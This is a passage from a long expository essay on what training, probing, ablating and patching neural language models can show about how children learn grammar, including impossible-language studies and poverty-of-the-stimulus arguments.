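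They also tested islands, which are clauses that a question word can't be moved out of (as in "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"), and the contraction "wanna", which is wrong in "Who do you wanna laugh?" The transformers, with three seeds per text, had to choose between a right and a wrong sentence:

| Accuracy in % (chance is 50) | 10M words, evidence removed | 10M words, evidence kept | 50M words, evidence removed | 50M words, evidence kept |
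|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 67.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 64.9 | 84.9 | 75.2 |

Keeping the direct evidence in the training text made little consistent difference. The largest gaps in accuracy were for "wanna", even though the text contained no direct evidence about it to remove. At 10 million words, the accuracy of the networks trained with the evidence kept in had a standard deviation of 11.4 points across three seeds, so much of that gap may be chance.

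All the scores from the filtered texts are above 50%, and Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn something about all four phenomena from indirect evidence. This is convincing for islands and, with 50 million words, for binding, but not for yes/no questions. After training on the smallest filtered text, a model that only counts sequences of up to five words, and so can't represent clauses, scored 60.7% on those questions, higher than the transformers. It also matched them on "wanna", with 77.4%. The transformers' accuracy on yes/no questions did not improve with more text, and was 51.9% after 100 million unfiltered words. The newer results therefore agree with those of Yedetore and colleagues on the rule they tested, even though the newer experiment used more text and a simpler choice between two sentences.

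Other results depend on the text and test used. Yang and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Padovani and others found no consistent benefit from child-directed language for learning syntax. Yang and colleagues' own networks did better on binding and "wanna" when trained on most of the speech-based texts than when trained on Wikipedia, but worse on yes/no questions. They also cite a 2025 study in which networks trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two kinds of syntactic island under stricter tests.

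The next experiment tested three biases that might help the networks learn grammar. In one condition, the network trained on nested brackets before it trained on English. In another, sentence diagrams guided which words it attended to, and in a third, its memory span started short and grew. The diagrams improved scores on broad grammar tests the most. Gains on the four disputed phenomena were smaller and uneven, so a bias that improves a network's English in general need not help where children's input provides the least evidence.

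Retraining a network for every suspected source of evidence is slow, and each of Leong and Linzen's networks took two days to train. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) studies grammatical generalisation with influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples affected a network's output without retraining it. These estimates can suggest which sentences to remove, but confirming that those sentences matter still requires removing them and retraining the network.

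Researchers can also train a network on more than text. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a fairly generic network on 61 hours of video frames and the accompanying transcribed speech. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled which frames went with which speech before training, accuracy fell to about chance, which shows that the network had learned from what the child saw while hearing a word.

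The experiment bears on the claim that children need special built-in assumptions to work out what their first words refer to. A general learner could match many of this child's words to the things they refer to without those assumptions. But the network received speech that adults had already divided into written words, and the main test used pictures from the same child's recordings. The experiment also tested word meanings, not grammar, so it doesn't show whether vision would have helped with yes/no questions.

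### Impossible languages

The experiments so far kept the text in English, but researchers can also turn it into a language that nobody could speak. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn such languages as easily as real ones and therefore can't teach us anything about human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this claim by training GPT-2 small on the BabyLM text and on altered versions of it, with five random seeds for each.

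They measured learning by perplexity, which is how uncertain a network is about the next token, so lower is better. A network that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

| Altered English | Rule | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | Highest |
| Fixed shuffle | One fixed order for each sentence length | Next highest |
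| Local shuffle | A fixed reordering within blocks of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Lower, rising with block size |
| Even-odd shuffle | Even-numbered tokens first, then odd ones | Close to English |
| Reversal | All or part of the sentence backwards | Slightly above its control |
| Late marking | A verb's number marker comes four tokens or words late | Barely above its control |

The controls for the last two had the same extra markers as the altered versions, since any added symbol affects perplexity. For late marking, Kallini and colleagues also measured how well the networks predicted the marker itself. The networks did best when it came directly after the verb, but they also learned to predict it four places later. By swapping internal activations between sentences, the researchers found that the networks handled agreement in much the same way in all three cases.

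These results refute the claim that GPT-2 learns everything equally well, but they don't yet show that it shares a human bias. Bowers (2025) objects in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the languages that were hard for GPT-2 to learn are simply more complex, or random.

The objection is right about the random shuffle, which raises perplexity for any learner. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, and even a perfect learner would have to spread its probability over all of them. If English allowed only one order for those words, shuffling them would multiply the perplexity by 120^(1/5), or about 2.6. A fixed shuffle, by contrast, turns each sentence into exactly one other sentence and can be undone, so a perfect learner could reach the same perplexity as on English. GPT-2's difficulty with fixed shuffles therefore does reveal a bias. Kallini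 and colleagues think this bias favours languages in which words that help predict each other stand close together, as they tend to in human languages.

Linguists care most about the languages whose rules depend on counting words, because many of them hold that human grammars never have such rules. The differences were smallest for these languages, and the control may not be the right one. The linguist Tim Hunter argues in a 2025 reply that the study does "not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones", whose rules refer to phrases. The control's rule puts a marker directly after the verb, which can also be described by position, as zero words after the verb instead of four. The test may therefore only show that GPT-2 learns short distances more easily than long ones.

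In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) raise the related objection that the ranking of the languages is arbitrary, because nothing in it explains why one language should be more impossible than another. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say which order of difficulty would have counted against GPT-2.

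*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether the result holds outside English by comparing real languages from several families with altered versions. It found that the networks' learning did not separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. This is a demanding standard, because some real languages may be harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to whether a human could learn them.

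Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared each language with its own altered versions. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and applied six alterations to each. In every case they recorded perplexity throughout training and took the average difference between the two curves:

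(1/N) × Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ)

Here B is the perplexity on the real language, M is the perplexity on the altered one, and N is the number of measurements. A negative result means the real language was easier.

It was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). The results varied widely by alteration. Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, while reversing the whole sentence, or exchanging its first and third tokens, made it harder in only two. Reversed English was easier to learn than its control, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found it slightly harder.

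Ziv and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 lacks the biases that shape human languages. In an earlier paper with Roni Katzir, they described language models as proxies for theories of human linguistic cognition. On that view, a theory that doesn't predict which languages exist has failed an important test. Bowers goes further and argues that success on some impossible languages falsifies language models as models of human learning.

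The count of 28 out of 54 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ziv and colleagues seem to have trained only one network per version. Nine languages, each with six altered and three control versions, make 81 versions, and they report about 81 hours of computing at about one hour per run. Many pairs of curves nearly coincided, and a different seed could have reversed the sign of such small differences. The count also gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that they divided text into tokens differently from the earlier studies and omitted a gradual start to training, and that these choices could have changed the results. They reply that a good measure of how easy a language is to learn shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That is fair, but it counts equally against the small differences Kallini and colleagues found for reversal and late marking.

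GPT-2 is clearly worse at learning thoroughly scrambled text than ordinary text, but nobody has shown that it reliably disfavours the orderly, unnatural rules at the centre of the dispute. Whether this makes it unlike a child depends on how well children would learn the same languages. Linguists' main evidence that children couldn't learn them is that no known language has such rules. But Ziv and colleagues themselves note that history and the demands of communication also affect which languages exist, and no one can test the inference directly by raising a child on one of these languages.

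## Experiments that change the inside of a trained network

The experiments on training data judged networks mostly by their output, but the two staircase networks described earlier produce the same output. If a researcher removes the second hidden unit from each, the first network fails only when both switches are up, and the second fails only when switch b is up alone. Changing the inside of a network can therefore distinguish between methods of computing the same output, which no test of normal behaviour could do.

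### Reading information out of a network

A real language model has far too many units to remove one by one and see what happens, so researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's activations. To find out whether a language model keeps track of singular and plural subjects, for example, they run it on many sentences and record the activations at one layer. They label each record "singular" or "plural" and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each activation hᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds a constant k, and answers "plural" if

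w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + k > 0

The network's own weights don't change. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain information about number.

The network may still not use that information. Anyone can read the customer's name off an invoice, but changing the name wouldn't change the total.

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In their control task, every word has a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be a 7. They reasoned that a probe could learn such labels only by memorising them, and defined

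selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and learns random labels with 90% accuracy, while a simpler probe scores 96% and 70%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, is 7 points for the first probe and 26 for the simpler one, so the simpler probe's success is stronger evidence about the network. In experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, and more selective.

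The reasoning has a gap, because a network's activations may reveal which word it has just read, and this makes the random labels easier for any probe to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a stricter control that shuffles the labels across whole sequences. On a task where guessing scores 50%, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes were almost perfect. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how compactly the labels can be described with the help of the activations. These refinements give better evidence that the activations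 contain the information, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Removing a property and correcting it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and measured how much worse its predictions became. They found which part of the activations a linear probe used to detect the information and deleted that part. If a layer had only two units, with activations 3 and 4, and the probe used only the first, the activations would become 0 and 4. The researchers then trained another probe on what was left and deleted what that one used, repeating this until no linear probe could detect the information.

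They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing that property harmed the network's predictions. A high probe score is therefore a poor guide to what a network relies on. If a removal does no harm, the network may still rely on the property, because a second copy of the information may have survived. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that deleting a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a fresh probe after the deletion is one way to look for surviving copies.

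In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had earlier tried correcting information instead of removing it. They studied an LSTM that chose between verb forms such as "suggests" and "suggest" after a long subject. Their probes used the upper layer's memory to classify the subject as singular or plural, with about 91% accuracy in sentences where the network chose the right verb and 65% where it chose the wrong one. Accuracy already differed at the subject, before the network processed any later noun that might have caused the error.

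They therefore paused the network just after the subject and applied a probe. They calculated how the probe's error would change with each activation, then moved every activation slightly in the direction that reduced the error:

new activation = old activation − 0.5 × (rate at which the error changes with that activation)

The network then processed the rest of the sentence. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", it had originally given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher probability. Its accuracy on the whole test rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and on grammatical nonsense sentences from 70.7% to 75.6%. The change had little effect on how well it predicted other words.

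The researchers gave the probe the right answer, so 85.4% doesn't measure what the network could do alone. The rise is evidence that the activations the probe found affect the choice of verb. The rise is modest, since about two thirds of the errors remained.

That study concerned one network and one kind of agreement. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, examined seven language models and 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For each phenomenon, they found the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When they set those units to zero and tested the models on pairs they had not used to find them, accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed random units. The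 average drop ranged from 0.8 to 20.9 points across models, so the method found important units in some models and hardly any in others.

Their newer finding is that tests of agreement share many of their top units. Tests of determiner–noun agreement ("this dog", "these dogs") shared 69% of these units with one another on average, and tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40%. The different types of agreement also overlapped with each other. Tests of quantifiers shared very few units, although linguists group them together too. Agreement therefore seems to be a real category inside these models, while some of the other categories linguists use are not.

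### Ablation and patching

Ablation means disabling part of a network, and its simplest form is setting units to zero. This can do damage far beyond the part removed. For example, a unit's activation might always be 5, and the next layer might have learned to subtract 5 from its input. The unit carries no information because it never varies, but setting it to zero shifts every later calculation by 5, and the network may fail at everything. Mean ablation avoids this by setting each unit to its average activation, which in this example is 5 and changes nothing. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their experiment with mean ablation and again found larger drops than for random units.

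If two units hold the same information and the network can use either, removing one has no effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need that information.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on one input and saves its activations, then runs it on a second input and, partway through, overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, those activations carried information that differed between the inputs and affected the output. The network produces the saved values in normal use, but it may never produce them in combination with the remaining activations outside the experiment.

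### Testing a hypothesis by swapping

Patching becomes a test of a particular algorithm when the researcher predicts what the new output should be. Take a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the hypothesis that it adds a + b first and then c. The researcher thinks that certain activations hold the intermediate sum. The test, called an interchange intervention, goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The intermediate sum should be 3, and the output is 6.
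2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6). The intermediate sum should be 9, and the output is 15.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the chosen activations with those from the source.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the swapped activations made no difference. An output of 12 fits the hypothesis, but it also fits two rivals, because each number in this source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. A less regular source separates them:

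| What the swapped activations hold | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 16 = 17 |
| a + c | 2 + 10 = 12 | 2 + 14 = 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap. If 900 of 1,000 pairs match, the accuracy is 90%.

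Kallini and colleagues used such swaps in their study of impossible languages. The base sentence had a singular subject, and the source sentence had the same subject in the plural. They counted a swap as successful if the network then gave a plural marker on the verb a higher probability than a singular one. Swapping the activations at the subject worked up to about the third layer. In later layers, the swap worked at the last position before the marker, where the network predicts the marker, so the information about number had moved there from the subject.

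A swap at one unit can fail even when the hypothesis is right, because a network may spread a quantity over several units. Suppose s = a + b, one unit holds 2s + 3c, another holds s + 2c, and the output is the first minus the second, which is s + c. On the base input the units hold 15 and 9, and on the first source they hold 36 and 21. Swapping only the first unit gives 36 − 9 = 27, and swapping only the second gives 15 − 21 = −6. But twice the first unit minus three times the second always equals s. With this formula and a similar one for c, the researcher can convert the units' activations into s and c, replace s = 3 with s = 9, and convert back. The units then hold 27 and 15, and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

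The translation is called an alignment map, and the theory behind it is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, such that intervening on a variable has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer the theory as a common language for explaining networks. They compare this task to cognitive scientists' task of explaining the human mind, and want to avoid just-so stories unrelated to how a network actually works.

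Researchers can't test every possible intervention, so they test swaps between inputs. They usually search for the map by training it, much as they would train a probe.

### Simulated brain damage

Some researchers damage a network without starting from an algorithm, to see whether it fails the way people with brain damage do.

In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a neural network to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a brain injury. A patient may read "peach" as "apricot", a mistake of meaning, but patients who do this also tend to confuse words that look alike. They trained the network to get from the spelling of 40 short words to features of their meanings, then removed some of its units or connections, or disturbed its weights. Damage in a single place typically produced both kinds of mistake, which suggests that a patient who makes both need not have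 separate injuries to the processing of meaning and the processing of letters.

The network reached an answer as its activations settled, step by step, into the nearest meaning it had learned. Words with similar spellings started this process close together, and words with similar meanings ended it close together. Damage shifted the boundaries between meanings, so the network could respond with a word that was similar in spelling or in meaning. The resemblance to patients' mistakes is informative because the network had learned to read correctly and had never been trained on those mistakes. It shows that one injury could be enough to cause both kinds of error, though not that any particular patient had only one.

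AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, brought lesions to modern language models. Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave models 240 of each and picked the 1% of units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words. They disabled these units in ten models, then disabled an equal number of random units instead, using three random sets per model. On BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%, the results included:

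| Model | Intact (%) | Language units disabled (%) | Random units disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 83.4 | 74.9 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 81.1 | 51.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84.8 | 51.4 | 83.6 |
| Mean of all ten | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |

In Gemma 2B, even random damage lowered the score by nine points.

The random control mattered more when the researchers looked for units specialised in other abilities. They located units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard sums with easy ones. Disabling these units in Phi-3.5 Mini lowered its average score on mathematics problems from 40.3% to 32.1%, while random damage did no harm. In Qwen2.5 3B, disabling such units lowered the score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but random damage lowered it to 39.4%. The researchers also looked for units that track what other people believe. Disabling these in Phi-3.5 Mini lowered its accuracy on questions about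 characters with false beliefs from 50.7% to 17.8%. Random damage also lowered it to 17.8%, so the drop doesn't show that the located units are specialised for social reasoning. Accuracy on questions about true beliefs rose in both cases, so the damage had probably pushed the model towards one type of answer. A follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), adds a comparison with the least active units.

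In an article from AlKhamissi's university, EPFL, the research team compares the damaged models with stroke patients who lose language while "everything else is intact". The comparison is limited, because some people with severe language impairments can still do arithmetic and reason about what others think, but a text-only model with its language units disabled can't do any task given in words, as the researchers acknowledge in their paper, and it receives all its tasks in words. AlKhamissi suggests testing models that also take images, which could show whether any other ability survives.

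In a follow-up study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) managed to separate language from reasoning in text-only models. They used six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by the output's sensitivity to that activation. For example, a difference of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2 give an estimated effect of 1.

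They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other version of each problem, and tested the model on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average if the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points if they didn't. Replacing language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 points and on everything else by less than half a point.

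This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that losing language units ruins performance on every task. Sentences differ from made-up words in almost every way, including having a meaning, so AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison picks out units that any verbal task may need. Han and colleagues compared language problems that differed only in something like "the key is" and "the keys are", so whatever both versions required cancelled out. They also changed a much smaller share of the units, one-tenth of what AlKhamissi and colleagues changed. Which units count as the "language" part of a network depends heavily on the comparison a researcher uses to find them.

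Han and colleagues argue that since brains and networks have both developed this division of labour, it may be a general feature of intelligent systems, as wings are a good solution for both bats and birds. Some neuroscientists think specialisation saves the brain energy. Nothing in a language model's training rewards it for using fewer neurons, so the result is good evidence that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy. It is weaker evidence that brains and networks arrived at specialisation independently, because the models learned from text written by people whose brains already divide the work this way. Han and colleagues checked whether similar vocabulary within each domain could explain the grouping. GPT-2, which can process the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They also note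 that nobody has directly tested many of the tasks against brain responses, so matching them to human brain networks was partly a hypothesis.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Lesion studies show which parts of a network matter, while causal abstraction is meant to show which algorithm the network uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction cannot do this if the map aligning the algorithm with the network can be arbitrarily complex. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it, at least for interventions that swap internal values between inputs.

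The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that every possible output can be produced from some activations at each layer. Both are plausible for real networks, at least approximately. Under these assumptions, a flexible enough map can identify the input (1, 2, 3) from its activations and calculate a + b itself. After the swap, it can produce activations that the remaining layers will turn into 12. It could do the same for b + c, so a perfect score would not favour either hypothesis.

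Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One of their tests used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm picks the answer based on the order in which the names occur. With a complex map, they got perfect interchange intervention accuracy from untrained networks with random weights. These networks had no method for finding the answer, so the method must have come from the map.

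Their result leaves several ways to make the technique informative:

- Researchers can allow only linear maps, like the one that recovered a + b from two units. In the largest network tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the network's own performance. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so.
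- They can report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the map, as in the older debate about probes.
- They can test the map on new material. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the map's training, the complex map's accuracy was low.

Sutter and colleagues don't think a single rule can determine how complex a map may be, and they recommend deciding case by case. A researcher who trains a map should at least try it on an untrained network too, because if it works equally well there, its success reveals nothing about what the network learned. The proof does much less to undermine Kallini and colleagues' swaps, which copied activations directly, without a trained map. Those swaps supported a smaller claim, about where information is rather than what algorithm the network runs.

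### From the network to people

Even with every control in place, these methods describe only the network, which is why Kieval objected to using them as a basis for surrogative reasoning. A researcher who establishes that a network adds a + b before c has only a hypothesis about how shoppers add up a bill, and has to test it on shoppers.

Shoppers who add b + c first get the same totals, so the researcher needs to test a consequence of the mechanism that rival mechanisms don't share. If the third price appears a few seconds late, shoppers who start with a + b can add the first two prices before it appears, while those who start with b + c have to wait. The two groups should therefore differ in how long they take after the third price appears.

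Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding could lead to a similar test. If people also handle different kinds of agreement with shared machinery, patients who start accepting "these dog" after a stroke should often start accepting "the dogs barks" too, and should develop trouble with quantifiers less often. To draw this prediction from the model, a researcher has to assume that its shared units correspond to something that a single injury can damage in a person. The same prediction should follow from models trained from other seeds, but not from a model that is equally good at grammar and uses separate units for different kinds of agreement. If it followed from that model too, the patients' errors would give no reason to prefer the shared mechanism.

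## What a network that learns shows about human learning

We can draw some conclusions about people from a network without showing that the two share a mechanism. If a linguist claims that nothing could learn a certain rule without innate knowledge of grammar, a single learner that learns the rule without that knowledge refutes the claim, however it works inside. Researchers call such a learner an existence proof.

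### A counterexample and what it refutes

The claim that no learner can acquire Y without X is false if a trained network really lacks X and has really acquired Y. People may still rely on X to learn Y.

Millière traces the argument to Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais, who applied it to word meanings in 1997. Their method, latent semantic analysis, counts how often each word occurs in each document, then compresses the table of counts so that words with similar effects on a passage's meaning end up close together, even if they never occur together. Each new passage slightly adjusts what the system has stored about many words. Landauer and Dumais considered this an existence proof that a general statistical learner can pick up word meanings on the scale of a child's growing vocabulary.

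Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, makes the same argument about grammar in a commentary on *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026). Ambridge thinks language models prove that a learner can acquire grammar without starting from abstract rules or categories such as "noun" and "verb", and adds that the models don't even build such categories, "except in the most distributed, emergent sense". But training may produce something like a category, since Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different tests of agreement rely on many of the same units. The models are therefore good evidence that a learner can start without categories, but weak evidence that it can learn grammar without forming any.

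Showing that a network can learn without an innate constraint also leaves open whether the constraint would help. Linzen (2019) recommends using networks to test whether particular innate constraints are necessary. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) treats it as equally important to ask whether a constraint makes acquisition easier, which it could do without being necessary.

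### Two versions of the poverty of the stimulus

In the best-known use of the argument, X is innate knowledge of grammar. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, say a weakness of the poverty argument for such knowledge is that it's very hard to assess what the linguistic evidence warrants. Training a network on that evidence is one way to assess this.

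In its strong form, the argument is that no amount of language would be enough for a learner without built-in grammar. Chomsky came close to this position in 1957 with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The sentence is grammatical and its reverse is not, but probably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky expected any statistical model to rule out both. Futrell and Mahowald report that as late as 2015, Everaert and others held that statistical methods without built-in structure could not distinguish "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?"

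The weaker form concerns only the speech that children hear. For example, English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" and "Who did you say that Sue loves?" but reject "Who did you say that loves Sue?" *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) cites the linguist Colin Phillips's analysis of 11,308 utterances to children. When the inner clause had no "that", speakers moved its object to the front 159 times and its subject 13 times. When it had "that", they moved something other than the subject twice and never moved the subject. If they moved subjects in the same proportion with "that" as without it, the expected number of cases would be only 2 × 13/159, or about 0.16. A child should therefore expect to hear none even if English allowed them.

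A network that learned this rule from the whole internet would refute the strong version but would not affect the weaker one. Researchers sometimes treat two compatible positions as rivals. In a passage that *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky describe a debate between the view that the success of networks means unbiased learners can learn languages with enough data and the view that people's ability to learn from sparse data implies a strong innate bias.

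### Did the network learn the rule?

It can be hard to tell whether a network has acquired Y, because its probabilities depend on much more than grammar. GPT-2 gives "Snails died the old" a probability of about 1 in 2⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 1 in 2⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because its words are more common. Researchers try to avoid this problem by comparing sentences that differ as little as possible.

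Ziv and colleagues tested eight models, trained on between 8.6 million and about nine trillion tokens, on the rule about "that" and two other patterns. In one of these, a question word must leave a gap in both of two clauses joined by "and". "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" is grammatical, but adding "Ann" after "loved" fills the second gap and makes it ungrammatical. On all three patterns, seven of the models preferred the ungrammatical version in the vast majority of cases. Only the largest, LLaMA 3.2 3B, did better.

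Ziv and colleagues call their test extremely lenient, because a model passed an item if it gave the right version even a slightly higher probability. But the two versions continue with different words, which in the third pattern were "soon" and "you". "You" is so common that a network might prefer it whatever it had learned about gaps, so the failures are less conclusive than the scores alone would indicate. Misra and Mahowald corrected for word frequency to avoid this problem.

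Recent versions of ChatGPT seem to follow the rule about "that", but Ziv and colleagues point out that the models' training text may include academic papers discussing it. A network that had learned the rule from such a paper would not be a useful counterexample, because children learn the rule without reading about it.

The result also depends on how broadly the linguist defines Y. In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt grant that language models discover islands in some questions. But islands interest linguists because the same restriction holds in sentences that look quite different. It rules out both "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need." After Howitt and others trained a model on sentences like "It was syntax that the humans needed", the model correctly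 applied islands to sentences of that type but stopped applying them to the type with "easy". A network may well have learned Y if Y is only the restriction on questions, but this model had not learned the general restriction.

### What the network started with

For the existence proof to work, the network must also lack X. Any network that generalises beyond its training data must have some inductive bias, and the proof fails if that bias amounts to X.

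Linguists and statisticians used to think that unless a learner was prevented from considering most hypotheses, it would memorise its data and generalise badly. Universal grammar, the innate knowledge that Chomsky proposed, was supposed to rule those hypotheses out. Then researchers found a pattern called double descent. As they made networks more flexible, errors on new data first fell and then rose, as expected, but fell again once the networks were more than flexible enough to memorise all their training data. Futrell and Mahowald explain that large networks can represent complicated solutions but tend to settle on simple ones.

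One such tendency is to avoid rules with high sensitivity, meaning rules where a small change in the input easily changes the answer. An example is deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, since changing any digit reverses the answer. A transformer can represent this rule, but training rarely finds it, because slightly different weights would compute something else. Human languages avoid such rules too, so the transformer's bias suits them even though it isn't specific to language. For example, no known language requires a word to contain an odd number of some sound.

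In a third commentary, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski reply that these supposedly soft, general biases are hidden hard biases. For instance, every network can compute only a fixed set of functions, and its preferences depend on its architecture. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every possible learner has hard restrictions in this sense, so the distinction is no longer useful. I don't fully agree with either side.

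The reply is fair, but a network's success is evidence that learners don't need a feature only if the network lacks that feature. A transformer has no built-in ban on rules that ignore phrases, so it can be a counterexample to the claim that learners need one. But it does have biases that suit language, so it can't refute the broader claim that learners need some bias of that kind.

In the dispute over impossible languages, Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2's biases partly match human language, while Ziv and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 lacks the biases that shape human language. Ziv and colleagues also note that others contest the idea of a bias-free network. If GPT-2 does lack these biases, it is a worse model of a child but a better counterexample to the claim that learning language requires them, because they can't explain its successes.

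### How much more text a network gets

Even a network that lacks X may have had other help that children don't get, most obviously far more text. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Ethan Wilcox and Elissa Newport compare 30 trillion words for large language models with roughly 100 million for a person, a ratio of 300,000 to one. Ziv and colleagues convert such figures into years by assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day and that a token is roughly a word. The last row below applies their rate to Wilcox and Newport's figure.

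| Learner | Tokens or words | Years at 30,000 words a day |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 0.8 |
| Network trained on the larger BabyLM text | 100 million | 9 |
| GPT-2 | About 8 billion | 730 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | About 9 trillion | About 820,000 |
| Large models, by Wilcox and Newport's figure | 30 trillion | About 2.7 million |

Lidz and Howitt refer to a model with 450 million years of input. At the same rate, that would be about five quadrillion words, over 160 times Wilcox and Newport's figure, so it is probably an exaggeration. Even by Wilcox and Newport's figure, models get vastly more input than people do.

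Networks trained on less text still have some advantages over children. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that the best BabyLM networks rivalled much larger models on some measures of grammar and understanding. But many of them went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times. A thousand passes through 100 million words amount to 100 billion words of practice, and a child can't replay a year of conversation. Another advantage, which Julie Kallini and Christopher Potts mention in their commentary, is that many language models effectively have perfect memory for long sequences of words.

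### Success with a handicap

Warstadt and Bowman, who proposed deleting evidence from a network's training text, also suggest that a network's success is more likely to carry over to children if the network had a handicap than if it had an advantage.

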